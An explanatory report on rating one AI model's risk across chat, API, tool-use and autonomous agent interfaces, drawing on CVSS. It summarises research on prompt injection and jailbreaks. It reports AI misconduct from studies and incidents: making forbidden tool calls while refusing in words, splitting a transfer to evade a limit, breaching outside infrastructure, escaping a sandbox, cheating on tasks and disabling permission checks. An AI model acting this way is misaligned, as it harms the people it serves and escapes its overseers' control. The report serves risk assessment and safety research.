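# Scoring the Risk of One AI Model Across Chat, API, Tool-Use and Autonomous Code-Execution Interfaces

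## The four interfaces and the software severity score taken as a model

A large language model is a set of numerical weights, fixed by training, that takes in text and produces more text. People use it through an interface, which is a means of access together with its permissions and safeguards. A company can offer the same weights as a chat product, a programming interface (API) that other software calls, an assistant that uses tools such as a search engine or a calendar, or an agent that writes and runs code unattended. Safeguards are anything outside the weights that limits harm, including content filters, approval steps, account checks and sandboxes (sealed-off environments where code can run without reaching other systems).

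Anyone assessing the risk of an AI model with these four interfaces has to decide whether one rating is enough or each interface needs its own, and whether a structured score could supply the ratings. Computer security has used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to score software flaws since 2005. It has been used and criticized for long enough to be worth studying before anyone builds another structured score.

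### One request through four interfaces

The owner of a small online shop might clear out old data by asking a model to delete the customers the shop no longer needs.

In a chat window, the shop owner types the request, and the provider has usually placed standing instructions before the conversation. The model cannot reach anything outside that conversation. It replies with advice, perhaps including a database command, and the records don't change until the owner runs the command. The owner therefore sees every action before it takes effect, but may not be able to tell a good command from a destructive one. The provider controls nearly all the safeguards. It filters requests and replies, ties them to an account, and can suspend the account.

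Through a bare API, a program sends the request. A developer writes that program and its standing instructions, while the shop's staff, or even its customers, may fill in the rest of the request. The model still only returns text. The developer's code might show that text on a screen for someone to check or pass it straight to the database. The provider sees the traffic in and out but generally cannot tell which happens. Some of the provider's safeguards remain, such as access keys, usage limits and often filters on its own servers. The chat product's warnings and standing instructions are gone unless the developer writes new ones.

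The developer of an assistant with tools gives it a set of functions, such as one that searches the customer table and one that deletes a row. The model calls a function by name, and the surrounding software runs it. Instructions come from the developer and the owner, but the result of each call also enters the model's input, and strangers may have written parts of it. If a customer types "delete every order" into a delivery note, the model could treat it as a command. The assistant can read or change whatever its functions and login allow. Many products require the owner to approve a consequential call by clicking on a message such as "Delete 412 records?" The other usual safeguards are a short list of permitted functions and a login with narrow rights.

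An agent that runs code autonomously works unattended. Its owner might set a task in the evening and see the result the next morning. In between, the model writes a script, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, possibly for hours. The owner gives one instruction at the start, and most of what the model reads afterwards is the output of its own earlier steps, along with files and web pages. Because the model can write its own code instead of relying on prepared functions, it can access anything that its account on the machine can access. Nobody reviews an action before it takes effect. Safeguards tend to be containment and recovery measures, such as a sandbox, restricted network access, backups and sometimes an automated monitor that can halt the run.

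These are typical arrangements, and products can mix them. A chat product may include a code runner, and a tool-using assistant is close to being an agent if its owner has switched off the approval step. An interface also differs from a deployment, which is one interface used by particular people, with particular data, permissions and safeguards. The shop's agent has the same interface whether it works on a copy of the database or the live one, but these are two deployments.

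### Hazard, severity, risk, capability and propensity

Calling the shop's agent "dangerous" could mean several things. A hazard is a potential source of harm, however likely that harm is. Here, the hazard is the deletion of records that the shop still needs. Severity is how bad the consequences would be if that happened. The deletion would be a nuisance if the shop had last night's backup, but it might end the business if there were no backup and the lost records included unpaid orders.

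Risk combines likelihood and severity in a particular setting. *Prioritizing patching*, Matt Wixey's article for the security company Sophos, quotes a common definition of risk as "the combination of the probability of an event and its consequences". Suppose the unattended agent deletes needed records in one run out of 200, and each such mistake costs the shop $10,000. The average loss is $50 a run. If the owner sets up a nightly backup, a mistake might cost only $200, and the average loss falls to $1 a run. The backup lowers the risk by reducing severity, while the hazard and the likelihood of a mistake stay the same. An approval step reduces the likelihood instead. If the owner catches half of the bad deletions before they happen, the average loss without a backup is $25 a run.

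Capability and propensity are properties of the model's behaviour. Capability is what a model can do when it tries, with given tools, such as writing a deletion command that works on this database and, if it has a connection, running it. Propensity is how often a model does something under given conditions, such as deleting customers with open orders when asked only to remove old customers. A highly capable model may almost never make that mistake, and a test of its database skills would not measure how often it does.

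Propensity affects the likelihood of an accident fairly directly. For deliberate harm, such as a dismissed employee asking the model to wipe the customer table, the likelihood also depends on how many people would try it and whether the safeguards stop them, which no test of the model alone can measure.

### The Common Vulnerability Scoring System

Around 2003, the organisations that published warnings about software flaws each rated them in their own way. In July 2003 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), which advises the US president, commissioned a project to replace these ratings with a common one. NIAC's *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2004) reports that CERT/CC (a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of flaws), Symantec, Internet Security Systems and Cisco all weighed different factors to reach a single number. Their systems did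 not consistently account for changes over time, and did not account at all for differences between users' environments.

The scales were not comparable either. *A Complete Guide to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 2.0*, by Mell, Scarfone and Romanosky, gives three examples. CERT/CC scored flaws from 0 to 180 and considered, among other things, whether the infrastructure of the Internet was at risk. SANS considered whether the flaw appeared in default configurations and whether it affected client or server systems. Microsoft used a proprietary system that tried to capture the difficulty of an attack and its overall impact. An administrator with hundreds of flaws to fix, in products from several vendors, could not use these ratings to rank them all together. NIAC wanted a replacement that was free to use, simple, adjustable to local conditions and able to describe any flaw in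 any kind of information system.

Cisco dates the public unveiling of CVSS to 23 February 2005. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit organisation, took over maintaining it that spring. Version 2 followed in June 2007, version 3.0 in June 2015 and version 3.1, mostly a clarification, in June 2019. FIRST released the current version, 4.0, on 1 November 2023, adding some factors and changing how the score is computed.

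A person who scores a flaw with CVSS chooses a level for each factor in a fixed list. The written list of those levels is called the vector. For example, the vector in GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-j4h9-wv2m-wrf7* (2025) begins `CVSS:4.0/AV:L/AC:L`, with a slash before each factor. The table below shows the full vector, one factor per row.

The flaw was in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At startup, the program built an operating system command that included the email address from the settings of the code repository the user was working in. An attacker who controlled those settings could put a command where the address should be, and the user's computer would run it. Eleven pairs follow the version number, each giving a factor and its level. The meanings in the table follow FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the official specification.

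| Written | Read aloud | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AV:L | Attack vector: local | The attacker needs access to the machine, or a user who opens something malicious on it |
| AC:L | Attack complexity: low | The attacker has no protective mechanism to get around |
| AT:N | Attack requirements: none | Success does not hang on special conditions, such as winning a race between two processes |
| PR:N | Privileges required: none | The attacker needs no account on the target |
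| UI:P | User interaction: passive | A victim must take part, but only by ordinary use, without overriding any protection |
| VC:H | Confidentiality of the vulnerable system: high | The attacker can read everything, or something whose exposure does serious damage |
| VI:H | Integrity of the vulnerable system: high | The attacker can alter anything, or something that matters seriously |
| VA:H | Availability of the vulnerable system: high | The attacker can shut legitimate users out, or do comparable damage to the service |
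| SC:N | Confidentiality of subsequent systems: none | The attacker learns nothing from other systems |
| SI:N | Integrity of subsequent systems: none | Other systems' data stay intact |
| SA:N | Availability of subsequent systems: none | Other systems keep running |

The first five factors concern how an attacker gets in. The other six concern the damage, first inside the flawed system and then beyond it. A published procedure computes the base score from the eleven levels. The score runs from 0.0 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1 and depends only on the properties of the flaw. This flaw has a base score of 8.5.

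FIRST sorts scores into four bands: Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0), with "None" for a score of zero. The Claude Code flaw is therefore High. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists only three bands for version 2 scores. High covers 7.0 to 10.0 in that version, so it includes a score of 9.5, which version 3 rates Critical.

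Two flaws in the same severity band can differ greatly. Wixey describes another High flaw, scored 7.5 under version 3.1, that an attacker can exploit from anywhere on the Internet without a victim's help. It lets the attacker read confidential data but not alter or block anything. The Claude Code flaw requires a victim's help but gives the attacker full access to the system. Both are rated High, and only their vectors show the difference. For this reason, Mell and colleagues wanted every published score to include its vector, and FIRST still makes this a condition of using CVSS.

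The maker of the flawed product, or an outside analyst, normally assigns the base score. For years the NVD aimed to add its own score to every publicly catalogued flaw, which gave users a second opinion. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the database, ended this practice after submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would analyse only the flaws that met certain priorities, and would no longer routinely score a flaw that the submitting organisation had already scored.

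### Severity and risk in CVSS

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes the base score as a measure of severity, not risk, and warns against using it alone to assess risk. The score reflects a reasonable worst case across all the places where the flawed software might run. For the shop, that means scoring the flaw as if there were no backup.

Users can adjust the score with two further groups of factors. Threat information can lower it, for example when nobody has reported an attack or published code that would make one easy. Environmental information can raise or lower it. In FIRST's example, a machine is on an isolated network, so an attack that would otherwise work from anywhere on the Internet has to start nearby, and the user can change the attack vector to match. FIRST considers a score with both adjustments "much closer" to risk, and asks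 publishers to label it CVSS-BTE to distinguish it from a base score alone, CVSS-B. A provider of AI models is in much the same position as a software vendor, since it knows what it ships but often doesn't know what its customers connect to it.

CVSS was only later described as a measure of severity alone. In 2004 NIAC promised a score for "the overall severity and risk" of a flaw. Wixey counted words in the specifications and found "risk" 21 times and "severity" three times in version 2, but "risk" three times and "severity" 41 times in version 4.0. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide*, published fourteen years after the launch, lists "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk" among that version's changes. By then many organisations had based rules on the score. In CyberScoop's *Infosec pros*, Pete Allor of the software company Red Hat complains about regulators and auditors who order firms to fix everything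 above a certain score, and blames "blind faith that someone's CVSS score is immutable for everything".

"Severity" has a broader meaning in CVSS than in the shop example, where it meant only how bad the consequences would be. Five of the eleven base factors describe how hard the attack is. FIRST rates a flaw that attackers can reach over a network as more severe than one that requires physical access, because it assumes more people could attempt the attack. The score therefore partly reflects likelihood, although officially it does not measure risk. Anyone who adapts CVSS to AI interfaces has to decide whether to keep this mixture of consequences and likelihood.

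A rating of this kind for chat, API, tool-use and autonomous interfaces would have to be both reliable and valid. It is reliable if scorers agree with each other. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, name comparable scores from different evaluators as the goal of CVSS. Likewise, two assessors who examine the shop's agent with the same facts should reach roughly the same interface rating. The rating is valid if it tracks what it claims to measure, so that interfaces with higher ratings are the ones where more harm occurs or the harm is worse. Agreement would not establish validity, because assessors who have all learned the same rubric can agree on a score that doesn't track harm.

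## Checking whether the interface changes the danger

Rating chat, API, tool use and autonomous code execution separately is worth the effort only if the same weights are more dangerous through some interfaces than others. The shop's deletion request suggests why they might be. An agent can run a command that a chat window can only display, so it has more capability. A model with tools may also comply more readily with a harmful request, which would be a difference in propensity. Tools bring in text from strangers, who may use it to manipulate the model. The same bad decision also does more harm if software carries it out before anyone has read it.

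### Capability

A person using a chat window can run the commands the model writes, so the useful measurement is how much further the model gets when it runs them itself. Measuring that would require testing the same model on the same tasks, once as an agent and once through a person who copies text back and forth.

So far, tests of attacks on computer networks have covered only the agent's side of that comparison. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs models against a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a full compromise takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, with an average of 16. Attempts used up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words), far more text than anyone would copy by hand between a chat window and a terminal. That suggests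 the interface adds a good deal to the danger, but AISI didn't test anyone attacking the network with a chat window, so its results don't show how much.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a different hazard, influence campaigns on social media. The two products have identical weights, but Fable, the public one, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic had a variant with reduced safety training run simulated campaigns, using tools to create accounts, post and track results. At the hardest level, its median score over eight attempts was 29.5 out of 32 for a campaign to discourage voting and 28.5 for one to inflame social divisions. A chat product could have written the posts, but Anthropic did not test how far a person would get by publishing them manually. The normally trained model refused both tasks, which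 suggests a low propensity for this misuse despite the high capability.

For some hazards, moving from chat to autonomous code execution may add little danger. Anthropic judges that the same model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Much of that help would be information, which a chat window delivers as well as an agent does.

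### Propensity: refusing in words and in actions

Developers have mostly used text both to train models to refuse harmful requests and to test whether they do. A model that has learned to write "I can't help with that" may not have learned to withhold the tool call that would carry out the request.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested this on six models at the frontier in February 2026. Each model acted as an assistant in six settings, including a pharmaceutical company, a school and a law firm, with four or five simulated tools that returned invented personal data. Each setting had seven harmful requests for things the rules forbade. Five used known techniques for getting around safety training, and two were plainly worded. Two further requests were legitimate.

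Every request also ran under three system prompts (the developer's standing instructions). The neutral prompt told the model to use its tools to help. The safety prompt also told it to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and the tool-encouraging prompt also told it to call tools first and freely. With repetitions and other variations, this produced 17,420 usable data points. A program compared each tool call with a fixed list of forbidden actions and counted a run as safe only if the model attempted none of them. For the harmful requests, the table gives the percentage of runs that were safe.

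| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 45 |

All six models sometimes refused in their final text after making a forbidden call in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira call this combination GAP. GPT-5.2 did it most. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, it refused in words in 266 runs, and in 211 of those (79%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share under the same prompt was 7%. The safety prompt reduced the problem but left 219 cases across the six models.

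Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. A model might query a database and then refuse to pass on the result because it contains personal data. The query was still forbidden, and in a real system it would already have accessed the data, but the user would not have received any of it.

Tools were available in all of these runs, so GAP can compare what a model writes with what it does, but cannot show whether the model would have behaved differently in plain chat. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared chat with tool use, using 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three across finance, healthcare, education and law. Each set made the same request in plain chat, with tools under ordinary wording, and with tools under pressure from the user. They ran the prompts on five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and scored the tool calls against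 20 forbidden actions.

The two measures look alike but count different things:

GAP rate = runs with both a written refusal and a forbidden call ÷ all runs

Conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools ÷ requests refused in chat

Conditioned divergence, the measure that Gupta and colleagues use, measures only whether a refusal in chat carried over to the interface with tools, regardless of what the model writes there. It excludes requests that the model accepted in chat, so a model can't raise or lower its figure simply by refusing more often. This isn't true of a GAP rate, which is zero for a model that never refuses in words, however many forbidden calls it makes.

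Qwen3-14B has the worst figures of the five models. It received 384 harmful requests in each form and refused 289 of them (75.3%) in chat. With tools and ordinary wording, it made unsafe calls on 150 of those 289, a conditioned divergence of 51.9%. It also made unsafe calls on 59 of the 95 requests it had not refused in chat (62%), for a total of 209. A chat refusal by Qwen therefore lowers the expected rate of unsafe calls only from 62% to 52%. For Llama-3.1-70B the rate falls from 48% to 23%, so its chat refusals are more informative but still a poor guarantee against unsafe calls.

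Command R 7B had the lowest conditioned divergence, at 10%. Gupta and colleagues attribute part of that to the model's low rate of tool use overall. It called a tool on only 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe.

### Tools or wording

One objection to these results is that the wording of the prompts changed along with the tools. Gupta and colleagues named specific tools in their tool prompts but not in their chat prompts, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the tools. The wording alone might have made the requests sound more like routine work.

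Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separately tested the changes involved in moving from chat to tool use. They gave eight open-weight models the same harmful requests under several conditions, using tasks from AgentHarm, an existing benchmark, and leaving out those that hinted at a particular tool. In one condition, the model had a system prompt describing it as an agent but no tools, and this had only small and inconsistent effects on refusal. In another, it could see the tools but was told to answer in ordinary prose. In the last, it was told to carry out the request. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused.

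| Model | Chat | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Tools visible, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 88.9 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 64.2 | 45.4 |

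Merely showing the tools lowered the refusal rate of all eight models by 6 to 39 percentage points. The drops in the last column are larger partly because the models were ordered to act, so the middle column is better evidence of the interface's effect. Some of the drop in both columns may come from a difference in scoring, because another model judged the chat answers while software scored the tool conditions by looking for calls to particular functions.

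*Mind the GAP* also provides evidence against the wording objection. Half its prompts named the tools and half described only the goal, and this made a significant difference for just one model, GPT-5.2. So the wording of the request probably explains some of the effect in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, but it can't explain the whole effect in every study.

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B both refuse about 94% of harmful requests in chat, but when told to act, one refuses 10% and the other 78%. Across the eight models, the correlation between the refusal ranking in chat and the ranking when told to act is about 0.24, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. An assessor with only chat results would have little idea which of these models is safest with tools. Larger models don't necessarily keep more of their refusals, since Qwen3-32B loses far more of them than Qwen3-8B.

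Both groups also looked for a cause inside the models. Rodríguez and colleagues found that, when tools were present, they could still distinguish harmful requests from benign ones using a simple readout of a model's internal activity. But at the same level of apparent harm, the model refused less often than in chat. Gupta and colleagues measured an internal signal associated with refusal and found it weaker with tools in four of their five models. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in the fifth, mostly because the model then made no call at all. On this evidence, models with tools still recognize harmful requests but are less likely to refuse them. Neither group can say which stage of training causes this.

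### How far the experiments carry

Many of the models were small or old. Gupta and colleagues tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, well below the frontier, and even the models in *Mind the GAP* have had successors since February. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) covers models that accept images as well as text, including Claude Opus 4.6. Every model failed to refuse more often with tools, on each of three sets of harmful requests. But the average increase was only 5.7 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.6's failure rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. The direction of the effect seems well supported, but its size depends so much on the model and the set-up that no single figure could serve as a standard penalty for adding tools.

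Simulated tools are another weakness. The tools in *Mind the GAP* returned everything to anyone, with no login or limits, while Gupta and colleagues recorded tool calls in their study without executing them. Real systems add obstacles that may make a model's behavior either safer or more dangerous.

A run can also count as "safe" because the model used no tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had by far the best rates in *Mind the GAP*, but under the neutral prompt it used no tools in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek V3.2. Among runs with at least one tool call, only 11% to 24% were safe, depending on the model. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead came mainly from avoiding tools. The range across the six models is narrow partly because, in most of the settings, any call to a tool that read personal data counted as forbidden. DeepSeek, oddly, had more safe runs when the prompt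 encouraged tool use, because it made fewer calls of every kind, for reasons nobody has found.

A model can still give a harmful answer without calling a tool. *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested seven small open-weight models on 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page that the model could fetch with a tool. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the requests, but it answered most of the others harmfully from its own knowledge, and its total rate of harmful responses was 67%. Across all seven models, 33.6% of the calls made on harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn. The tool could only read pages, so a call did no damage by itself, and about a quarter of the calls ended in a harmless response.

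The same experiments give some evidence that refusal in words and refusal in actions are partly linked. Nawal and colleagues trained their models on 80 plain-text refusals and no tool calls. In three models, this cut tool calls on harmful requests by 20 to 62 percentage points and left nearly all benign calls intact. In the other four, it damaged ordinary tool use or broke the model's output. Text training can carry over to actions, but a developer would have to check the result for each model.

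All of these studies use malicious requests, but the shop owner's problem is more often an honest request that the model handles badly. There is less evidence about such requests. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a rule against splitting payments to get around it. The requests were ordinary, though in some the user was vague or claimed special authority. A model declined a chat request to move $2,000 and cited the limit, but when it got the same request with a transfer tool, it sent $1,000 twice. Llama 3.1 broke the rules or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguous ones.

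That contrast overstates the effect of the interface, because a model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer. The fair comparison is with forbidden advice in chat, which Llama 3.1 never gave and Mistral 7B gave in 18% of requests of two types. Both models are now old. The experiment does show that a model can state a rule correctly in one interface and break it in another without an attacker.

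### System prompts and the difference between chat and API

In *Mind the GAP*, changing the system prompt moved safe-call rates by 21 to 57 points with no change of interface. Gupta and colleagues found that a safety prompt reduced Gemma 3's conditioned divergence from 25% to 3%, but Qwen3-14B's only from 63% to 39%. These differences match or exceed most of the drops that Rodríguez and colleagues found when they merely made tools visible. A rating for "tool use" that doesn't specify the system prompt would average over very different products.

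System prompts are also one of the main differences between a chat product and a bare API. In Anthropic's election-related tests of Mythos 5.1, the interface made no measurable difference. Anthropic tested the model on 300 harmful prompts, both through the API with no system prompt and with the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat product. The model responded harmlessly to 99.67% of them through the API and to all of them on claude.ai. In longer conversations, it responded appropriately 90% of the time through the API and 88% on claude.ai, a difference well within the margin of error.

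The interface did affect how models handled harmful requests in general. Anthropic credits the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt with improving how Mythos 5.1 handles these requests, and reported the same for Claude Opus 5. When safety tests found weaknesses in some areas of Mythos 5, Anthropic largely addressed them by changing the claude.ai system prompt and left fixing the weights to later models. Developers who use Mythos 5 through the API don't get that fix unless they write an equivalent prompt.

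The September card also gives refusal rates for agents, but the subject of the tests changes along with the interface. Without production safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests in the coding agent Claude Code and 85.7% of malicious tasks when it operated a computer. The Claude Code test used 61 requests about cyberattacks, while the computer-use test used 112 tasks about surveillance, harmful content and abuse at scale. The apparent decline from chat to computer use may therefore have nothing to do with the interface.

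### Manipulation by outsiders

The customer who types "delete every order" into a delivery note is attempting prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in material the model will read during another task. This risk hardly exists in a plain chat window, where such text can arrive only if the user pastes it in. When the interface lets agents read outside material, one planted message can reach every agent that reads it.

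Developers have begun to publish success rates for these attacks by product surface, the kind of environment the agent works in. Gray Swan, a security company, selected 1,804 attacks from its public competitions and ran them on Fable 5.1 in 37 scenarios. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 4.1% of cases where the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 0.3% of coding cases and 0.0% of cases involving other tools. The overall rate was 1.0%.

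The gap was far wider for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to figures VentureBeat took from the model's February 2026 system card. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. On a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The number of attempts matters as much as the interface. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. The observed rate was 78.6%, which implies that every attempt failed in some scenarios, while in others one succeeded quickly. A scorer could honestly describe the same interface as 18% or 79% vulnerable, so either figure is meaningful only if the scorer also states the number of attempts and the safeguards.

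Computer use was the weakest surface in both cards, which is decent evidence that the interface makes a difference. However, the scenarios differ between surfaces, so part of the gap may reflect task difficulty. The weights also varied. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a risky cybersecurity or biology request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and this happened in roughly half of the coding runs. Attacks rarely succeeded against either model, and the rates were similar, so the substitution probably didn't distort the result. An assessor attributing an attack success rate to one set of weights would still have to check for substitution.

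These rates also change quickly, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the model. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Opus 5, and no successful attacks on the model's browser agent in 129 scenarios. The September card gives a 15-attempt rate of 4.8% for the same model. By then Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results. Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give false reassurance, since a model that resists them may still be vulnerable to new ones.

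### Consequence

Even if a model makes the same mistake equally often through two interfaces, the danger differs if only one of them turns the mistake into an action. CVSS has three factors for damage beyond the flawed system. A chat product with no connections would score "none" on all three until a person acted on its reply, while an agent with a network connection could score "high" on all three.

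Safeguards can stop a model's bad decision from causing harm. In some runs in *Mind the GAP*, software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as without these safeguards, although a change of less than 10 to 13 points would have been too small to detect. Under the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and personal data then appeared in its reply fell by 6 to 31 points.

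In cases involving OpenAI's agents, the safeguards have failed outside a simulation. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal evaluation had breached parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Fortune, 2026). The same article reports that OpenAI agents had been running a message board on a German wiki.

A chat window alone could not have produced either of these events, since each required the model to act on someone else's machine. They are weaker evidence of how much the interface was to blame. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, which covers the incidents at OpenAI and similar ones at Anthropic, reports that the companies largely blamed minor operational mistakes that gave the agents online access, and hard or impossible tasks that led the agents to cheat. The same agent in a properly sealed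 sandbox would have had the same capability and propensity, but the outside companies would have noticed nothing. The consequences seem to depend more on what the agent can reach than on the fact that it runs code.

Confinement can fail too. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low severity. UK AISI reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of the institute's routine cyber evaluations. It also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

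These incidents can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody has published the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. METR, which evaluates AI systems, catalogues 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, but the catalogue covers only agents, so it can't be used to compare them with chat. Disclosure is also uneven. After the wiki story, OpenAI said neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents*.

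Anthropic does give one rate, from monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or started further agents with those checks disabled, to finish the user's task. A million responses could still include almost 100 such cases, and the harm from each would depend on what the agent's account could access.

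## Deciding what receives a score

An interface changes how dangerous a model is, but so do the system prompt, the safeguards and the access that each customer grants. An assessor therefore has to settle what to rate before choosing how to rate it. The candidates are the model, the interface, the deployment and the single finding, which is one specific weakness that someone has identified. For the online shop, they would look like this:

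| Unit | What the assessor would rate | Who has the facts | What would make the rating out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the weights can produce a working deletion command, and how often they produce a wrong one | The provider | New weights |
| Interface | The provider's agent product, with its usual permissions and safeguards | The provider | A change to the tools, filters or system prompt |
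| Deployment | The agent at work on the live customer table, with or without a backup | The shop | A change to the data, the login or the backup |
| Finding | An assistant that obeys a delivery note reading "delete every order" | Whoever found the weakness, and the provider | A fix |

A model rating takes the least work, because the provider needs only one for each release, but it doesn't account for tools or permissions. A deployment rating comes closest to measuring risk, but the provider would need at least one for each customer and usually can't see details such as whether the customer has a backup. A provider can finish all its interface ratings before release, because it ships only a few interfaces, but it has to guess how people will use them.

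### Flaws and capabilities

CVSS scores findings, and the glossary in FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) for version 3.1 defines the vulnerable component as the one that has the flaw "and that would be patched". A dangerous capability has no patch, because a developer who removed it would remove much of the product. For example, a model that can write a script to delete old customer records can also write one to delete all of them. A software vendor can list the versions that contain a flaw, and the score stops mattering to customers who update, whereas a capability lasts as long as the model is on sale.

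CVSS also measures damage relative to what the software was meant to allow. FIRST tells scorers to count only the access or other harm that results from exploiting the flaw, and it defines a successful attack as something an attacker does. The shop gave its agent permission to delete rows. If the agent misinterprets an honest request and deletes customers with unpaid orders, the shop loses records, but CVSS doesn't score the loss because nobody attacked the shop or gained unauthorized access.

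Adding up findings would not produce a rating for the interface either, because the number of findings depends on how hard people have searched. A new agent with no reported flaws would look safer than a chat product that researchers have tested for years.

The CVSS unit fits AI better when a safeguard has failed. Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards. The scale rates one technique at a time, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The rating depends on how far the technique takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak is a flaw in the safeguard, so a developer can often fix it by improving a filter, though the capability behind it stays in the weights.

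Even these ratings change over time, whereas a CVSS base score is supposed to stay constant. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could find the flaw at that date, the jailbreak would be serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output gives an attacker nothing new and the jailbreak scores zero. A rating of a whole interface would have the same problem, because the danger of a capability depends partly on what attackers can already get elsewhere. Such a rating would therefore need a date and a stated point of comparison.

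Despite the mismatch, someone rating interfaces can still copy CVSS's fixed list of factors and its published vector. But they can't assume that definitions written for flaws will work for capabilities, and they need another way to cover accidents.

### A flaw in a shared library

The closest software parallel to a model with several interfaces is a library, a package of code that many programs include. The library's maintainers don't know how every program uses it. The same flaw may be disastrous in one program and harmless in another.

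FIRST advises scoring a software library for a reasonable worst case and stating the assumptions. Its example is a library that converts images. Some programs will pass it unchecked images received from strangers over a network, so the scorer should assume a network attack. If the library might run with normal or high privileges, the scorer should assume high privileges.

Anyone scoring a program that embeds the library must then choose the levels again. If the program opens only files already on the computer, the attack vector changes from network to local. If it never calls the faulty function, the score for that program is 0. The FIRST guide for version 4.0 keeps this advice almost unchanged.

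Both guides also allow more than one base score for a flaw that affects several versions, platforms or operating systems. For example, an attack might be easy on an old operating system and hard on a newer one with better built-in protection. Each score needs its own full vector and a note of the products it covers. A publisher who gives only one score must give the highest.

In this parallel, the model is the library, and the chat product, API, assistant and agent are programs that embed it. FIRST's guidance would then support a separate rating for each interface, with its own vector. A provider that wanted a single rating would have to default to the one for its most dangerous interface, usually the autonomous agent. This is safe, but it would make a chat window with no connections look as dangerous as an agent with a login to the company's servers.

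The word "reasonable" needs more care with AI than with libraries. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, it means a plausible, high-impact case that matches how people typically deploy the product, which may be less severe than the worst imaginable case. The version 3.1 guide excludes configurations in which someone has deliberately disabled security features or ignored the vendor's instructions. A literal reading would exclude an assistant whose owner has switched off the approval step. But an unattended agent normally runs without approval, so an AI score would need its own list of reasonable configurations.

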